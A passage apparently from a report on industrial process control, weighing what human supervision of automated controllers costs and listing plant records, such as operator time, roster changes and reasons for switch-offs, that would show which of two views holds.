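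Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one word for arrangements whose costs differ by a factor of 20. None of the laws discussed earlier requires a dedicated person to watch each controller. The cyber-security agencies' advice would be expensive to follow if a plant took it to mean permanent approval of every action, but a plant that took it as a reason for a six-month advisory trial would spend little.

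The following records would help to decide between the two positions:

| What to record | Supports the critics if | Supports the opposing view if |
|---|---|---|
| Operator minutes per controller, in quiet hours and in upsets | Supervision takes about as long as manual control did | It takes much less, even in upsets |
| Posts on the shift roster before and after | The plant had to add one | The roster stayed the same or shrank |
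| Reason for each switch-off | The crew had no time to watch | The controller was faulty or badly maintained |
| Reason for each rejected project | Supervision used up the expected saving | Data, integration or a small saving was the obstacle |

A DCS normally logs the time of operator entries and mode changes, so a plant could estimate part of the cost of supervision from existing records. Measuring the time operators spend only watching would require a short study in the control room. Rejected projects would provide the best evidence of whether this cost holds back adoption, but companies rarely publish the business case for projects they rejected. The next survey of executives could help by listing engineering review, operator time and outside assessment as separate barriers.
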